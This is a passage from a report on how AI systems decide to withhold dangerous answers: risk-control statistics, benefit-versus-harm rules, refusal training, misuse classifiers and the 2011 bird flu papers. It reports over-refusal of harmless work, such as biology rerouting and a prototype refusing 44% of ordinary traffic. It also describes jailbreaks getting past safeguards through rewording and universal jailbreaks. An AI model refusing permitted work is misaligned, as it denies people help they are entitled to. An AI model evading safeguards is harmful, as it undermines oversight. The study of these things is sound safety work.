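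*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) calculates the fewest questions any such method must refuse. Suppose a model gets 24 of 100 questions wrong, and at most 10% of the answers it gives may be wrong. Even if it refused only questions it would get wrong, it would have to refuse 15.6 of them on average, leaving 8.4 wrong answers among 84.4. In general, the minimum share of questions refused is (error rate − limit) / (1 − limit).

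The same formula shows how many refusals in the million-question example come from imperfect estimates. With the threshold at 0.93, the layer released one dangerous answer among about 990,000. An estimate that ranked every dangerous question above every harmless one could have achieved the same result by withholding 99 answers. The other 9,999 refusals result from ranking errors.

A low error rate on known questions may be luck, so conformal risk control adds an allowance for chance. The operator measures the error rate at each threshold on questions with known labels, then calculates how high the true rate could plausibly be. She picks the most permissive threshold at which that higher rate is within the limit. For example, if a check catches all of 230 dangerous test questions, she can be 90% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of dangerous questions like those.

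The calculation requires no knowledge of how the model works. *C-SafeGen* (2026) uses it to bound the risk that a language model produces unsafe text, either by calculating the risk of given configurations or by finding configurations that meet a given limit. Jawad and colleagues adapt the idea to guards that return only "block" or "allow" and so have no threshold to adjust. They test written instructions instead and aim for 90% confidence. One of their two search methods found no instruction that met the limit in 4 of 12 settings.

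All of these methods assume that future questions and test questions are drawn at random from the same pool. Kotte tested what happens when this assumption fails by setting thresholds on one dataset and applying them to another, using tasks such as picking out names in text and answering factual questions. The error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. A monitor that was given the correct answer to every question, including those the model had not answered, gave no false assurance in any of the 16 cases.

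A policy layer could not use such a monitor, because nobody observes what a withheld answer would have caused. The questions it receives would also change over time, because thieves learn from refusals. Jawad and colleagues state that their guarantee fails if the mix of attacks, the users or the model changes, and that it doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

Test questions are also hard to label. Kotte could look up whether an answer was correct, but a question about eagles may lead to a theft months later or to none. Operators would have to ask wardens to mark the test questions they consider dangerous. The method would then limit how often the layer releases an answer that a warden would have withheld, which is not the same as the probability of H. If 1 in 10,000 questions is dangerous, finding 230 of them would also mean sorting through about 2.3 million questions. Operators could write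 dangerous questions themselves, but these might not resemble the ones that thieves ask.

Amer and colleagues recommend that anyone who sets such a policy state the tolerated error rate, the pattern of use, the kind of adversary, and who reviews mistakes. For the eagle district, the statement might be: "The layer releases at most 1% of the answers that our wardens consider dangerous, for the mix of questions we received in 2026, from people who ask each question once. The chief warden reviews complaints." This statement doesn't cover a collector who rewords his question a hundred times, or anyone who asks in 2027 if the mix of questions has changed.

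## Weighing scientific benefit against the chance of harm

The 2026 rule compares the Predictor's estimate of how much an answer raises the log-odds of H with a threshold α, and it has no term for the answer's value. Suppose one answer would be a step towards a cure for a fatal disease and another would satisfy a hobbyist's curiosity. With α set to 0.69, the policy layer withholds both answers if the estimated rise is 1.61 for each, and releases both if it is 0.5.

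A benefit affects the decision only if it lowers the probability of the harm H, as it did for the nurse who asked about an antidote. If H is an engineered epidemic, a cure for an unrelated disease would not affect the decision.

Bengio and colleagues require only that the layer's criteria be explicit and audited, so the criteria could include a benefit term. Lu and Bengio go further and want the Predictor to estimate "likely benefits, harms, and uncertainty" before an AI agent takes an important action. For a software patch, for example, the Predictor would estimate how likely the patch is to repair a vulnerability, interrupt an essential service, or introduce another weakness, and the layer would compare these estimates with safety thresholds. Lu and Bengio give no formula for how large a chance of repair would justify a given chance of an outage.

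### An expected-value rule

Under one formula, the layer withholds an answer if the chance of harm the answer adds, multiplied by the size of the loss, exceeds the benefit. Each answer therefore has its own threshold, equal to the benefit divided by the loss, which is expressed as a probability instead of a rise in log-odds.

In the earlier example with one malicious asker in a million, answering added 8 in 10 billion to the chance of mass harm. Suppose that harm would kill a million people, and that the answer saves 0.01 lives on average, perhaps because one such answer in 10,000 leads to a treatment that saves 100 people. The threshold is 0.01 divided by a million, or 1 in 100 million. The added chance is 12.5 times smaller, so the layer releases the answer. If answering the hobbyist carries the same risk but saves only 0.0001 lives on average, the threshold is 1 in 10 billion, and the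 layer withholds the answer.

A million answers like the first would cause 800 deaths on average and save 10,000 lives. That average reflects about a 1 in 1,250 chance of a million deaths, and no deaths otherwise. If the true risk were 12.5 times higher, the chance of a disaster would still be only about 1 in 100, so a million releases without one would hardly help to distinguish the two risk levels.

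The verdict reverses if the harm estimate is more than 12.5 times too low. Either of two errors from the earlier example would leave the added chance just below the threshold if it occurred alone. The average share of malicious askers could be 11 in a million, or they could be ten times as skilled as estimated from the records. If both are true, the added chance is almost nine times the threshold. Overestimating the benefit has the same effect as underestimating the harm, so a harm estimate four times too low combined with a benefit estimate four times too high would also reverse the verdict.

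### Learned Hand's formula

American negligence law has a similar rule, which Judge Learned Hand stated in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944, the *Anna C*, carrying flour, broke loose from a New York pier after men from a tug had adjusted her lines. She hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but the bargee who looked after her had left the evening before, and nobody noticed the leak.

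The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss because the bargee was absent. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P times L. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He held that the barge should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours in a crowded wartime harbour, while accepting that a bargee must be able to go ashore at times.

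For a policy layer, the precaution is withholding the answer, and its burden is the benefit people lose. Under the formula, the layer should withhold when that benefit is less than the added probability of harm times the loss, which is the expected-value rule. Hand also explained that no general rule could determine when a bargee may leave the barge, because the danger grows in a storm or a busy harbour and the precautions an owner must take change with it. A single α for every question ignores such differences in the burden.

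Courts apply the formula after an accident, but the layer would have to apply it beforehand. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts treat an AI system's predictions as a proxy for foresight when they trace responsibility to the people behind it. An operator who logged the estimates for every release would therefore leave courts evidence of what it expected and how much risk it thought the benefit justified.

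### Limits that no benefit can override

The formula breaks down if the possible loss is unlimited. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis of the fear that a particle collider might destroy the world, points out that the expected loss is then zero if the probability is exactly zero, but infinite if it is one in a trillion. The rule would therefore make the layer withhold any answer that added to the risk, whatever disease it might cure. A finite loss of 8 billion lives would still lower the threshold in the example to about 1 in 800 billion. The answer adds 640 times that much risk, so the layer would withhold it.

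Operators could instead set a cap on the added chance of catastrophe, above which the layer withholds an answer regardless of its benefit. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on aligning AI models with a written specification, includes a similar rule. Under it, the model should weigh the probability, severity and reversibility of harm against the value of a response, but research value may not outweigh "a real risk of uplift toward mass casualties". The rule gives no numerical threshold for a "real" risk, which a policy layer would need.

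A cap on the threshold protects against exaggerated benefits. Under the expected-value rule, someone who convinces the operators that answering his question will save 1,000 lives raises its threshold to 1 in 1,000, which would let through almost anything. With a cap, the layer still withholds any answer whose estimated probability of harm is above the limit, including some answers whose large benefits are real.

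A third design adds a middle zone in which people decide whether to release an answer, similar to the middle region in Britain's scheme for industrial risks. The table compares the designs for a harm that would kill a million people. The cap is 10 in 10 billion, and below it the second design applies the expected-value rule. In the third design, the layer releases answers that add less than 1 in 10 billion to the probability of harm, and people decide on answers that fall between that limit and the cap.

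| Answer | Added chance of harm | Lives saved on average | Expected value | Cap | Cap with middle zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step towards a cure | 8 in 10 billion | 0.01 | release | release | people decide |
| Hobbyist's question | 8 in 10 billion | 0.0001 | withhold | withhold | people decide |
| Major new treatment | 50 in 10 billion | 1 | release | withhold | withhold |
| Textbook detail | 0.1 in 10 billion | 0.000001 | withhold | withhold | release |

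The expected-value rule withholds the textbook detail because the detail's benefit is even smaller than its tiny risk. A system that followed this rule would be useless for ordinary curiosity. The lower limit in the third design prevents this problem.

People reviewing questions in the middle zone can ask who wants the answer and why, as committees that review dangerous research already do. But if 1% of a million questions fell in the zone and each took half an hour, reviewing them would take 5,000 hours.

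### Arguments about counting benefits

The main argument for a benefit term is that withholding answers also leads to deaths. In the example, withholding a million answers prevents 800 deaths on average, but 10,000 people die who would otherwise have been saved. Those 10,000 are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients whom an undiscovered treatment would have saved.

Benefits are often harder to estimate than harms. A step towards a cure may fail in trials, or another laboratory may find it a month later. The layer should measure benefit as it measures harm, by comparing the outcomes with and without its answer. If a researcher could find the same answer in a library within a week, the system saves her at most a week.

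Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, try to weigh both sides of requests that could help attackers or defenders. Experts rate each request on five scales:

- how much of an attack the answer would carry out
- how much harm the attack could do, including whether people could reverse it
- how much technical expertise the answer supplies
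- how much the answer helps defenders
- how often legitimate users make such a request

They assess harm from a single response but add up defensive value across all users, because many people benefit a little while a few capable attackers do most of the damage. They call their scales a synthesis of expert judgment and leave each organisation to choose its own risk tolerance. An expected-value rule has to count harm and benefit over the same number of answers. Otherwise it might compare the 0.0008 deaths from one answer with the 10,000 lives that a million answers save.

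Operators cannot recall an answer after releasing it, and nobody can undo a million deaths. This is a reason to wait, since operators can still release a withheld answer later. Waiting makes most sense if better evidence about the risk will arrive soon. But people also die waiting for treatments, and those deaths are just as permanent. If the million answers would go out evenly over ten years, each year of delay would lead to 1,000 deaths on average and prevent 80.

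The people who benefit from an answer may also not be the people it puts at risk. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from nuclear power, describes Fletcher's principle of non-reciprocal harm. Under this principle, a party that imposes far more risk on its victims than they impose on others should be strictly liable, meaning it pays even if it was careful. Two drivers on the same road endanger each other about equally, but a company that releases a dangerous answer endangers people who have never used its system and pose no similar risk to anyone.

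Strict liability would give the company a reason to treat the loss as its own, but few companies could pay the $1 trillion they would owe at $1 million for each of a million deaths. An operator could instead give more weight to deaths that an answer causes than to deaths that it prevents. With a weight of 10, the threshold in the example falls to 1 in a billion and the layer still releases the answer, but with a weight of 13 it withholds it. The factor of 12.5 therefore allows for moral disagreement as well as for error.

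### When not answering is dangerous

Withholding an answer can itself be dangerous, as in the nurse's case. Bengio and colleagues say that the threshold needs a separate analysis in such cases, but they do not provide one.

Suppose a health ministry asks during an epidemic whether an existing drug blocks the virus. The same answer would help someone alter the virus to resist the drug. The layer checks two harm events, each of which would kill a million people.

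| Harm event | Chance if withheld | Chance if released | Change in log-odds | Change in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The epidemic kills a million people | 20% | 12% | −0.61 | −80,000 |
| Someone releases an altered virus that kills a million people | 0.01% | 0.11% | +2.40 | +1,000 |

With the threshold at 0.69, the second check withholds the answer, even though releasing it would prevent 80 times as many deaths as it would cause. Applying the rule to silence as well would not help, because withholding the answer raises the log-odds of the first event by only 0.61, below the threshold. The rare harm counts for more because its probability rises elevenfold.

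The expected-value rule would release the answer. A rule with a single harm event H that covered a million deaths from any cause would also release it, but, like other broad versions of H, this one would hide many smaller risks.

An exception for emergencies gives people a reason to claim one falsely. The Predictor should not treat an asker's claim that an epidemic is under way as proof, and the layer could require confirmation from a health agency before it used a different rule.

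The operators could also choose what happens after a "noprediction". For agents, Bengio and colleagues call for a conservative default action when a proposed action looks too risky. In the epidemic, the default could be to send the question to a laboratory that is allowed to see the answer and would then advise the ministry. Fewer people would learn how the drug works, but people would be dying during the delay.

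### Partial answers

The 2026 rule allows only the full answer or none. Under *SIGMA*'s rules, a model should consider partial help, a safer route to the same goal or a referral before refusing outright, and should also weigh the drawbacks of a watered-down answer.

A Predictor could give a partial answer by stating the probability of a less specific statement, or by giving a range instead of an exact number. If its estimate is 0.67, it could truthfully answer "between 0.5 and 0.8", but not 0.5. The layer could check several versions and release the most useful one that passes. To meet the requirement for explicit criteria, operators would have to write down how the layer chooses.

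Suppose a partial answer in the mass-harm example keeps 80% of the benefit, or 0.008 lives. It raises a malicious asker's chance of success from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 4,000, whereas a full answer raises it to 1 in 1,000. The partial answer's added chance of harm is 0.5 in 10 billion. The table shows the average number of lives saved minus deaths caused if both harm estimates are too low by the same factor.

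| Harm estimates | Full answer | Partial answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.0092 | 0.0080 |
| 12.5 times too low | 0 | 0.0074 |
| 50 times too low | −0.0300 | 0.0055 |

The partial answer does slightly worse if the harm estimates are correct, but better if they are too low by a factor of more than about 2.7.

Withholding part of an answer only works if the missing part is the dangerous one. *WildSEEK* (2026) evaluates how language models answer people seeking information. Its scoring guide counts an incomplete answer as harmful if it brings a malicious reader measurably closer to their goal. Partial recipes fail, and so do specific names that greatly narrow a search, even with a perfunctory warning. An answer passes if it stays at a conceptual or defensive level and leaves all the key steps to the reader. By this standard, the partial answer in the table fails because it improves the asker's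 chances by a quarter. The guide scores only uplift, so the 0.008 lives would not change the result.

Linder and colleagues give an example with a clearer dividing line. They rate a request to scan a private program for common vulnerabilities as a minimal contribution to an attack, but the rating rises to "meaningful" if the request also asks for code that exploits them. A layer could deliver the scan, which a defender needs, and withhold the exploit code. An attacker could still collect partial answers across many requests, a weakness that Linder and colleagues acknowledge in their ratings.

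### Who should estimate the benefit

The person asking often knows most about what an answer is for, but also has the strongest reason to exaggerate its benefits. Linder and colleagues had their experts ignore stated intentions and judge the technical content, because malicious users can hide their aims. The content of a scientific question may not be enough to show whether the answer could help lead to a cure, so operators would need other evidence, such as the asker's published work.

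Developers have a commercial reason to overstate benefits. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI, warns against presuming that developers can accurately predict good outcomes when they claim that harm is impossible to predict. A developer who relies on a benefit estimate should therefore have to estimate harm by the same method and with the same allowance for error.

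The Predictor could estimate the probability of benefit as well as harm. Operators would define a benefit event, such as "by 2040, a treatment based on this answer has saved at least 1,000 people", and ask for its probability with and without the answer. Training could include such questions, as it does questions about harm. But the layer that withholds answers would then be pursuing good outcomes as well as avoiding bad ones, which would make the system more like an agent.

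A benefit term would also weaken the 2026 safety argument. A dangerous answer could then get through if the Predictor overstated the answer's benefit, not just if it understated the harm. More Predictors might therefore count as dangerous, and R_shell, the largest dangerous fraction in any loss band, could rise. A cap would limit this problem, because overstating the benefit has no effect above the cap.

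People would still have to decide what the benefits are worth. The Predictor can estimate how likely a proof is to settle an old problem in mathematics, but not how much risk of death the proof would justify. *SIGMA* lists informational, educational, creative, economic, emotional and social value among the things to weigh, and none of these is easy to convert into lives. Operators could publish a conversion that others can dispute, or count only lives in the formula and leave the other benefits to the people who decide cases in the middle zone.

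## Comparison with trained refusals and misuse classifiers

Companies already withhold some chatbot answers from the public, mainly by training the chatbot to decline certain requests and by running separate misuse classifiers that score requests and replies for forbidden content. Researchers have tested both methods on real conversations, but the closest thing to a test of the refusal rule in a Scientist AI is the 2024 slot-machine simulation.

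### Refusals learned from feedback

To train refusals, developers collect harmful and harmless requests and show the model good replies to them, including polite refusals. Raters, who may be people or another model applying a written policy, then score the model's own replies, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rated replies more likely. After many rounds, the model declines requests similar to those where raters preferred a refusal.

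The chatbot returns only text, so an operator cannot see how close a decision was. Developers must retrain the model to move the boundary between answering and refusing, but a user can sometimes get around it by rewording a request.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI asked the company's o3 model twice for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it began by asking to be told how to do it. They argue that refusal training makes a model judge a request's apparent intent, although the danger lies in the answer.

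Trained refusals also do little against people who try hard to get past them. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled prompts that testers had written to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from Anthropic's chatbot Claude. About 16% succeeded against a version without safety training, and about 14% against the version trained to refuse. The testers had designed these prompts to beat safeguards, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary requests.

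A model that refuses less often can also refuse fewer malicious requests, even when no one sets a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent, without the extra safeguards that customers get. Of the models tested, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and ambiguous security tasks most often and refused malicious ones least often.

### Safe completions

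Before GPT-5, OpenAI rewarded models according to whether they were right to refuse. With GPT-5, it adopted a method called safe completions, which scores the reply itself. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Then each reply earns a reward equal to its safety score times its helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1.

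Suppose a collector asks which ledge holds an eagle nest and when the parents leave it. With invented scores, the reward works as follows.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ledge and the hours | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong hints about the ledge | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| General facts about nesting, and a guided tour to book | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

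The reward discourages both the dangerous reply and the useless one. Unlike the 2026 refusal rule, it includes a term for the benefit of an answer. The weakness of such a term is that a very helpful answer can make up for a mild violation, and here the hints earn slightly more than the reply that breaks no rule.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in whether they had learned refusals or safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, two models that differ in many other ways too. Human reviewers saw pairs of replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour.

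| Model | Replies rated safe | Judged the more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled model, refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusals) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair supports the modest conclusion that the new training made replies more useful without making them less safe. On malicious prompts, model-graded helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. The scale gives a bare refusal 1 and safety advice 2, so part of the gain comes from how it treats refusals. Yuan and colleagues report helpfulness instead of a needless-refusal rate. The method doesn't require running a separate model when a user asks a question.

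OpenAI also tested 620 prompts related to biological risk. Among the replies that broke the policy, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's could do moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two kinds of training were equally safe on these prompts in the controlled comparison, so some of GPT-5's advantage may come from its other improvements.

### Constitutional Classifiers

A misuse classifier is a separate model that can block a reply regardless of what the chatbot has learned. Anthropic's classifiers are based on a constitution, a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of school chemistry and forbids content about acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes thousands of requests and replies for each category. Developers translate, paraphrase and disguise these to make more examples, add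 harmless text from contractors, and train the classifiers on the result.

Sharma and colleagues tested a design in which one classifier scores the request and another scores the reply, updating its score after each token (a word or part of a word) the chatbot writes. The system blocks the request if the first score crosses its threshold and stops the reply if the second does.

Anthropic can change these thresholds without retraining. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) within fixed limits on false alarms. For example, the classifiers could add at most 5 percentage points to the refusal rate on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that look harmful. The thresholds therefore depend on how many needless refusals the company will tolerate, whereas α is meant to reflect how much added risk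 people will accept.

Anthropic invited 405 people to break an early prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all forbidden questions. About 183 of them took an active part. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody submitted a jailbreak that answered all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable.

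An improved version, limited to chemical weapons, cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 sampled ordinary conversations and required 23.7% more computation. The same method with a constitution covering all four kinds of weapon had a false-alarm rate of about 1.74%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

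*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that scores the reply together with the request, since a reply can look harmless on its own. To save money, a probe then screens conversations before they reach this classifier. The probe applies a simple formula to the chatbot's internal activity, which has already been calculated, so it adds little computation. In a month of traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, it sent about 5.5% of conversations to the full classifier. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's log-odds.

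| System | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Share of live traffic refused | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate classifiers | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for request and reply | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic estimates that the last system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The saving is large and well supported. The evidence for better protection is thinner, because the last row rests on a single serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At the earlier design's rate, testers would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

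Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% rate in 2025. The drop is about 32% compared with the earlier design in the table, which Cunningham and colleagues tuned to similar limits. Two of the intermediate systems had even lower refusal rates.

### What companies block in 2026

Since the summer of 2026, a flagged request to Claude has often gone to a weaker model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June with nearly all biology questions rerouted this way. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers, and Engadget's *Anthropic says Opus 5 can nearly match its top-performing model for half* wrote that many users found the restrictions heavy-handed. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, one observer joked that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made",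 and some sessions stopped mid-task.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company chose this deliberately so that people in other fields could use the model while its researchers refined the classifier. In August, after several weeks of rewriting the constitution and retraining, Anthropic cut biology reroutings by about 85%. That figure is relative, so it does not show how many harmless questions still trigger the classifier. Anthropic concedes that the model is not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development.

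The table gives examples of the rules for the general public.

| Model | Request | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, since August | Interpreting lab results, learning biology | Usually answers |
| Claude Fable 5, since August | Virology, toxicology, molecular design | Goes to Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Scanning source code for weaknesses | Answers |
| Claude Opus 5 | Writing code that exploits a weakness | Goes to Opus 4.8 |
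| Claude Opus 5.5 | Most cybersecurity tasks | Goes to Opus 4.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Secure code review | Answers |
| GPT-6 Astra | Creating exploits | Blocked |

The Opus 5 rules come from *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, which adds that files, search results and any other input to the model can trigger rerouting. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes the rerouting on Opus 5.5. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 keeps Opus 5's cyber policy but temporarily has a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while the company works on false alarms.

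OpenAI also combines trained refusals, classifiers, and later detection of abuse that got through to counter cyber abuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra the company's first model to reach the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the company will eventually open complex workflows to trusted users in a programme called Daybreak.

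Anthropic sells one model with two levels of safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 is for everyone, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same model with looser safeguards for vetted security teams and life scientists. On a benchmark of scientific tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a gap Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. As early as May 2025, Anthropic was exempting some users from its classifiers after manually checking whether their organisation was legitimate and how well it protected information.

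### Who receives the refusals

A refusal rate of 0.05% is negligible for most users, but the refusals fall mainly on people who ask about the forbidden field. If 1% of all questions concerned biology or chemistry and every refusal fell among them, the classifier would refuse 5% of those questions. Sharma and colleagues likewise found the rise in false alarms more noticeable on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

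The biosecurity organisation SecureBio built a benchmark, BioTIER, to measure this directly. Its 542 prompts, written by specialists with doctorates, cover catastrophic topics that models should help with only by special permission, risky topics that should be open to verified researchers, and harmless biology. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports scores for models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November 2026. One Anthropic model answered about 37% of the harmless prompts at first and 57% by early November. Most other scores stayed flat, but SecureBio had already found that a model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. A refusal rate published at launch may therefore be out of date within weeks.

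### A category and a consequence

All of these numbers measure whether a system answers questions in categories its developers have forbidden. A system that blocks 95% of jailbreaks does not necessarily prevent 95% of the harm. The 5% that succeed might include the one that leads to serious harm, or the people who were blocked might have been unable to use the answers.

Sharma and colleagues made a rough attempt to bridge this gap with a model they call illustrative. It treats a weapons project as a chain of independent steps and assumes, based on their most successful tester, that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. An attacker who needed detailed answers at ten steps would have about a 0.6% chance of getting them all. Like the calculation that hidden harm needs thousands of wrong judgments, the model assumes independent errors, but a universal jailbreak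 would produce a detailed answer at every step.

The eagle district example shows how the methods differ. In it, the operators forbid "locations of protected nests" and allow "general eagle biology" in both the classifier's constitution and the policy for safe completions. The refusal-trained model has learned to decline requests that sound criminal. The harm estimate uses the earlier H about egg theft, with a trigger threshold of 0.69. The outcomes are invented but follow from how each method works.

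| Question | Trained refusal | Safe completion | Misuse classifier | Harm estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger asks whether eagles nest in the northern valley | answers | gives general facts | blocks | withholds (rise of 1.12) |
| He adds that he wants the eggs | refuses | refuses, suggests a tour | blocks | withholds |
| A verified ornithologist asks | answers | gives general facts | blocks | releases (0.04) |
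| A stranger asks about a nest in a published atlas | answers | gives general facts | blocks | releases (about 0) |
| A stranger asks which drones can lift an egg | answers | answers | allows | depends on what the Predictor knows |

The classifier treats the first four rows alike because the answer belongs to the same category each time. A cover story is therefore unlikely to get past it, but it also blocks the ornithologist unless the operators exempt her by hand, as Anthropic does with vetted scientists. The harm estimate distinguishes the four cases because it compares what each asker could do with and without the answer.

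The last column looks better than it should because the example supplies correct probabilities. If the system underestimated the probability in the first row by 0.43, it would release the nest's location, and errors of about that size were typical in Potash's test. Anthropic knows roughly how often its classifiers make mistakes, but nobody has measured how often a Predictor would get such a row right.

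Companies make a crude version of the with-and-without comparison, but for whole models. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities unavailable anywhere else, so it reroutes dual-use questions to Opus 5. If anyone can already use Opus 5, its answer adds little to the risk. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, noted that Opus 5 looks marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology, and asked why Fable needs strict biology filters if Opus 5 does not. Anthropic's explanation was that Opus 5 wastes effort checking itself and misjudges the scope of tasks. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, it applied the stricter biology safeguards. If harm estimates for individual answers were good enough, companies could use them to avoid blocking or unblocking a whole field with each release.

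### New hazards and outside checks

To cover a new hazard, a classifier's operators have to notice it, add it to the constitution, generate examples and retrain. Fable 5's revision took several weeks, although that was to loosen the rules. Trained refusals and safe completions require retraining the chatbot itself, which is a larger job. With a harm estimate, the drone question needs no new rule, since H already covers theft by any method. This is the strongest argument for estimating consequences. This advantage depends on the Predictor having learned, or the operators having told it, that thieves have started using drones.

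A classifier misses any category that its constitution leaves out, just as the policy layer misses any harm that no H covers. The chatbot's trained refusals might still catch some of these cases, because the raters' examples include many kinds of wrongdoing. This is a reason to keep more than one method.

Sharma and colleagues published their constitution, but an auditor still has to test with prompts whether the trained classifier follows it. The policy layer would give an auditor more to inspect, namely H, the threshold and the two estimates behind each refusal. Those estimates would be harder to check, though, because specialists can tell an auditor the same day whether a question belongs in a forbidden category, but none can confirm that an answer raises the chance of theft from 1% to 3%. Running BioTIER on a policy layer would at least test whether it withholds the most dangerous tier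 and releases the harmless one, and would put a harm estimate and a classifier on the same scale for the first time.

### Scores that look like probabilities

A classifier's score, which lies between 0 and 1, estimates whether a conversation resembles the ones its developers labelled harmful, not the probability of harm. This estimate is too high when harmful conversations are rarer in real traffic than in the training data.

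Cunningham and colleagues use "calibrated" to mean that they set a classifier's threshold so that it flags 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. They do not check whether nine in ten conversations that score 0.9 are harmful. They also deliberately let some scores differ from the probability of harm. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless words, and one of them later turns dangerous. An ordinary training objective would push the score for the shared opening to 0.5, the correct chance that the conversation will end badly. Their objective lets the probe score the opening as harmless, because a score of 0.5 might stop the innocent conversation too. This is sensible for a filter, but a Predictor trained this way would underestimate the chance of later harm.

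Developers could calibrate the scores by having experts label a sample of real traffic and measuring what fraction of conversations at each score are forbidden. As with conformal risk control, though, the result would still describe a category of conversation rather than the chance of harm. To estimate harm, operators would have to multiply it by how much a forbidden answer raises the chance of H for this asker, which the Predictor is supposed to supply.

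Yuan and colleagues come closer to rating consequences by having a reasoning model grade the harm in replies as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on its potential severity and likelihood. The grader measured harm only after the fact and took no part in deciding what users received. Its grades are not probabilities checked against events, but they account for severity, which a single yes-or-no H does not.

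### Cost

The policy layer needs at least two harm estimates for every answer. If each takes as much computation as the answer itself, the check adds 200% to the computation, compared with about 1% for Anthropic's latest classifiers. Averaging over the Explainer's hidden statements would require even more.

Operators could borrow the two-stage design and use a low-compute probe to select the questions that need a harm estimate. If the probe sent 5.5% of questions on for an estimate, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the overhead would fall to about 11%. But the 2026 theorem assumes that the refusal rule checks every query, so it would not cover the other 94.5%. If the probe missed a dangerous question, the answer would reach the user without a harm estimate. The probe is most likely to miss questions about hazards that were absent from its training data.

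## Human review bodies that withhold dangerous findings

Trained refusals and misuse classifiers are recent, but people have decided for decades whether to withhold scientific findings from the public. Like a policy layer, they had to judge what a finding would let a reader do that he could not already do. The best-documented case concerns two papers on bird flu.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison each submitted a paper on the H5N1 bird flu virus. It rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Each team had produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Health officials wanted this information because nobody had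 known whether the virus could adapt to spread among mammals. The papers also contained details that could help someone make such a virus.

Fouchier had already presented his result at a conference. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and biosecurity experts objected to his plan to publish the details. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had paid for the work, and US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review both manuscripts. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that the board had no legal power to stop or change the papers.

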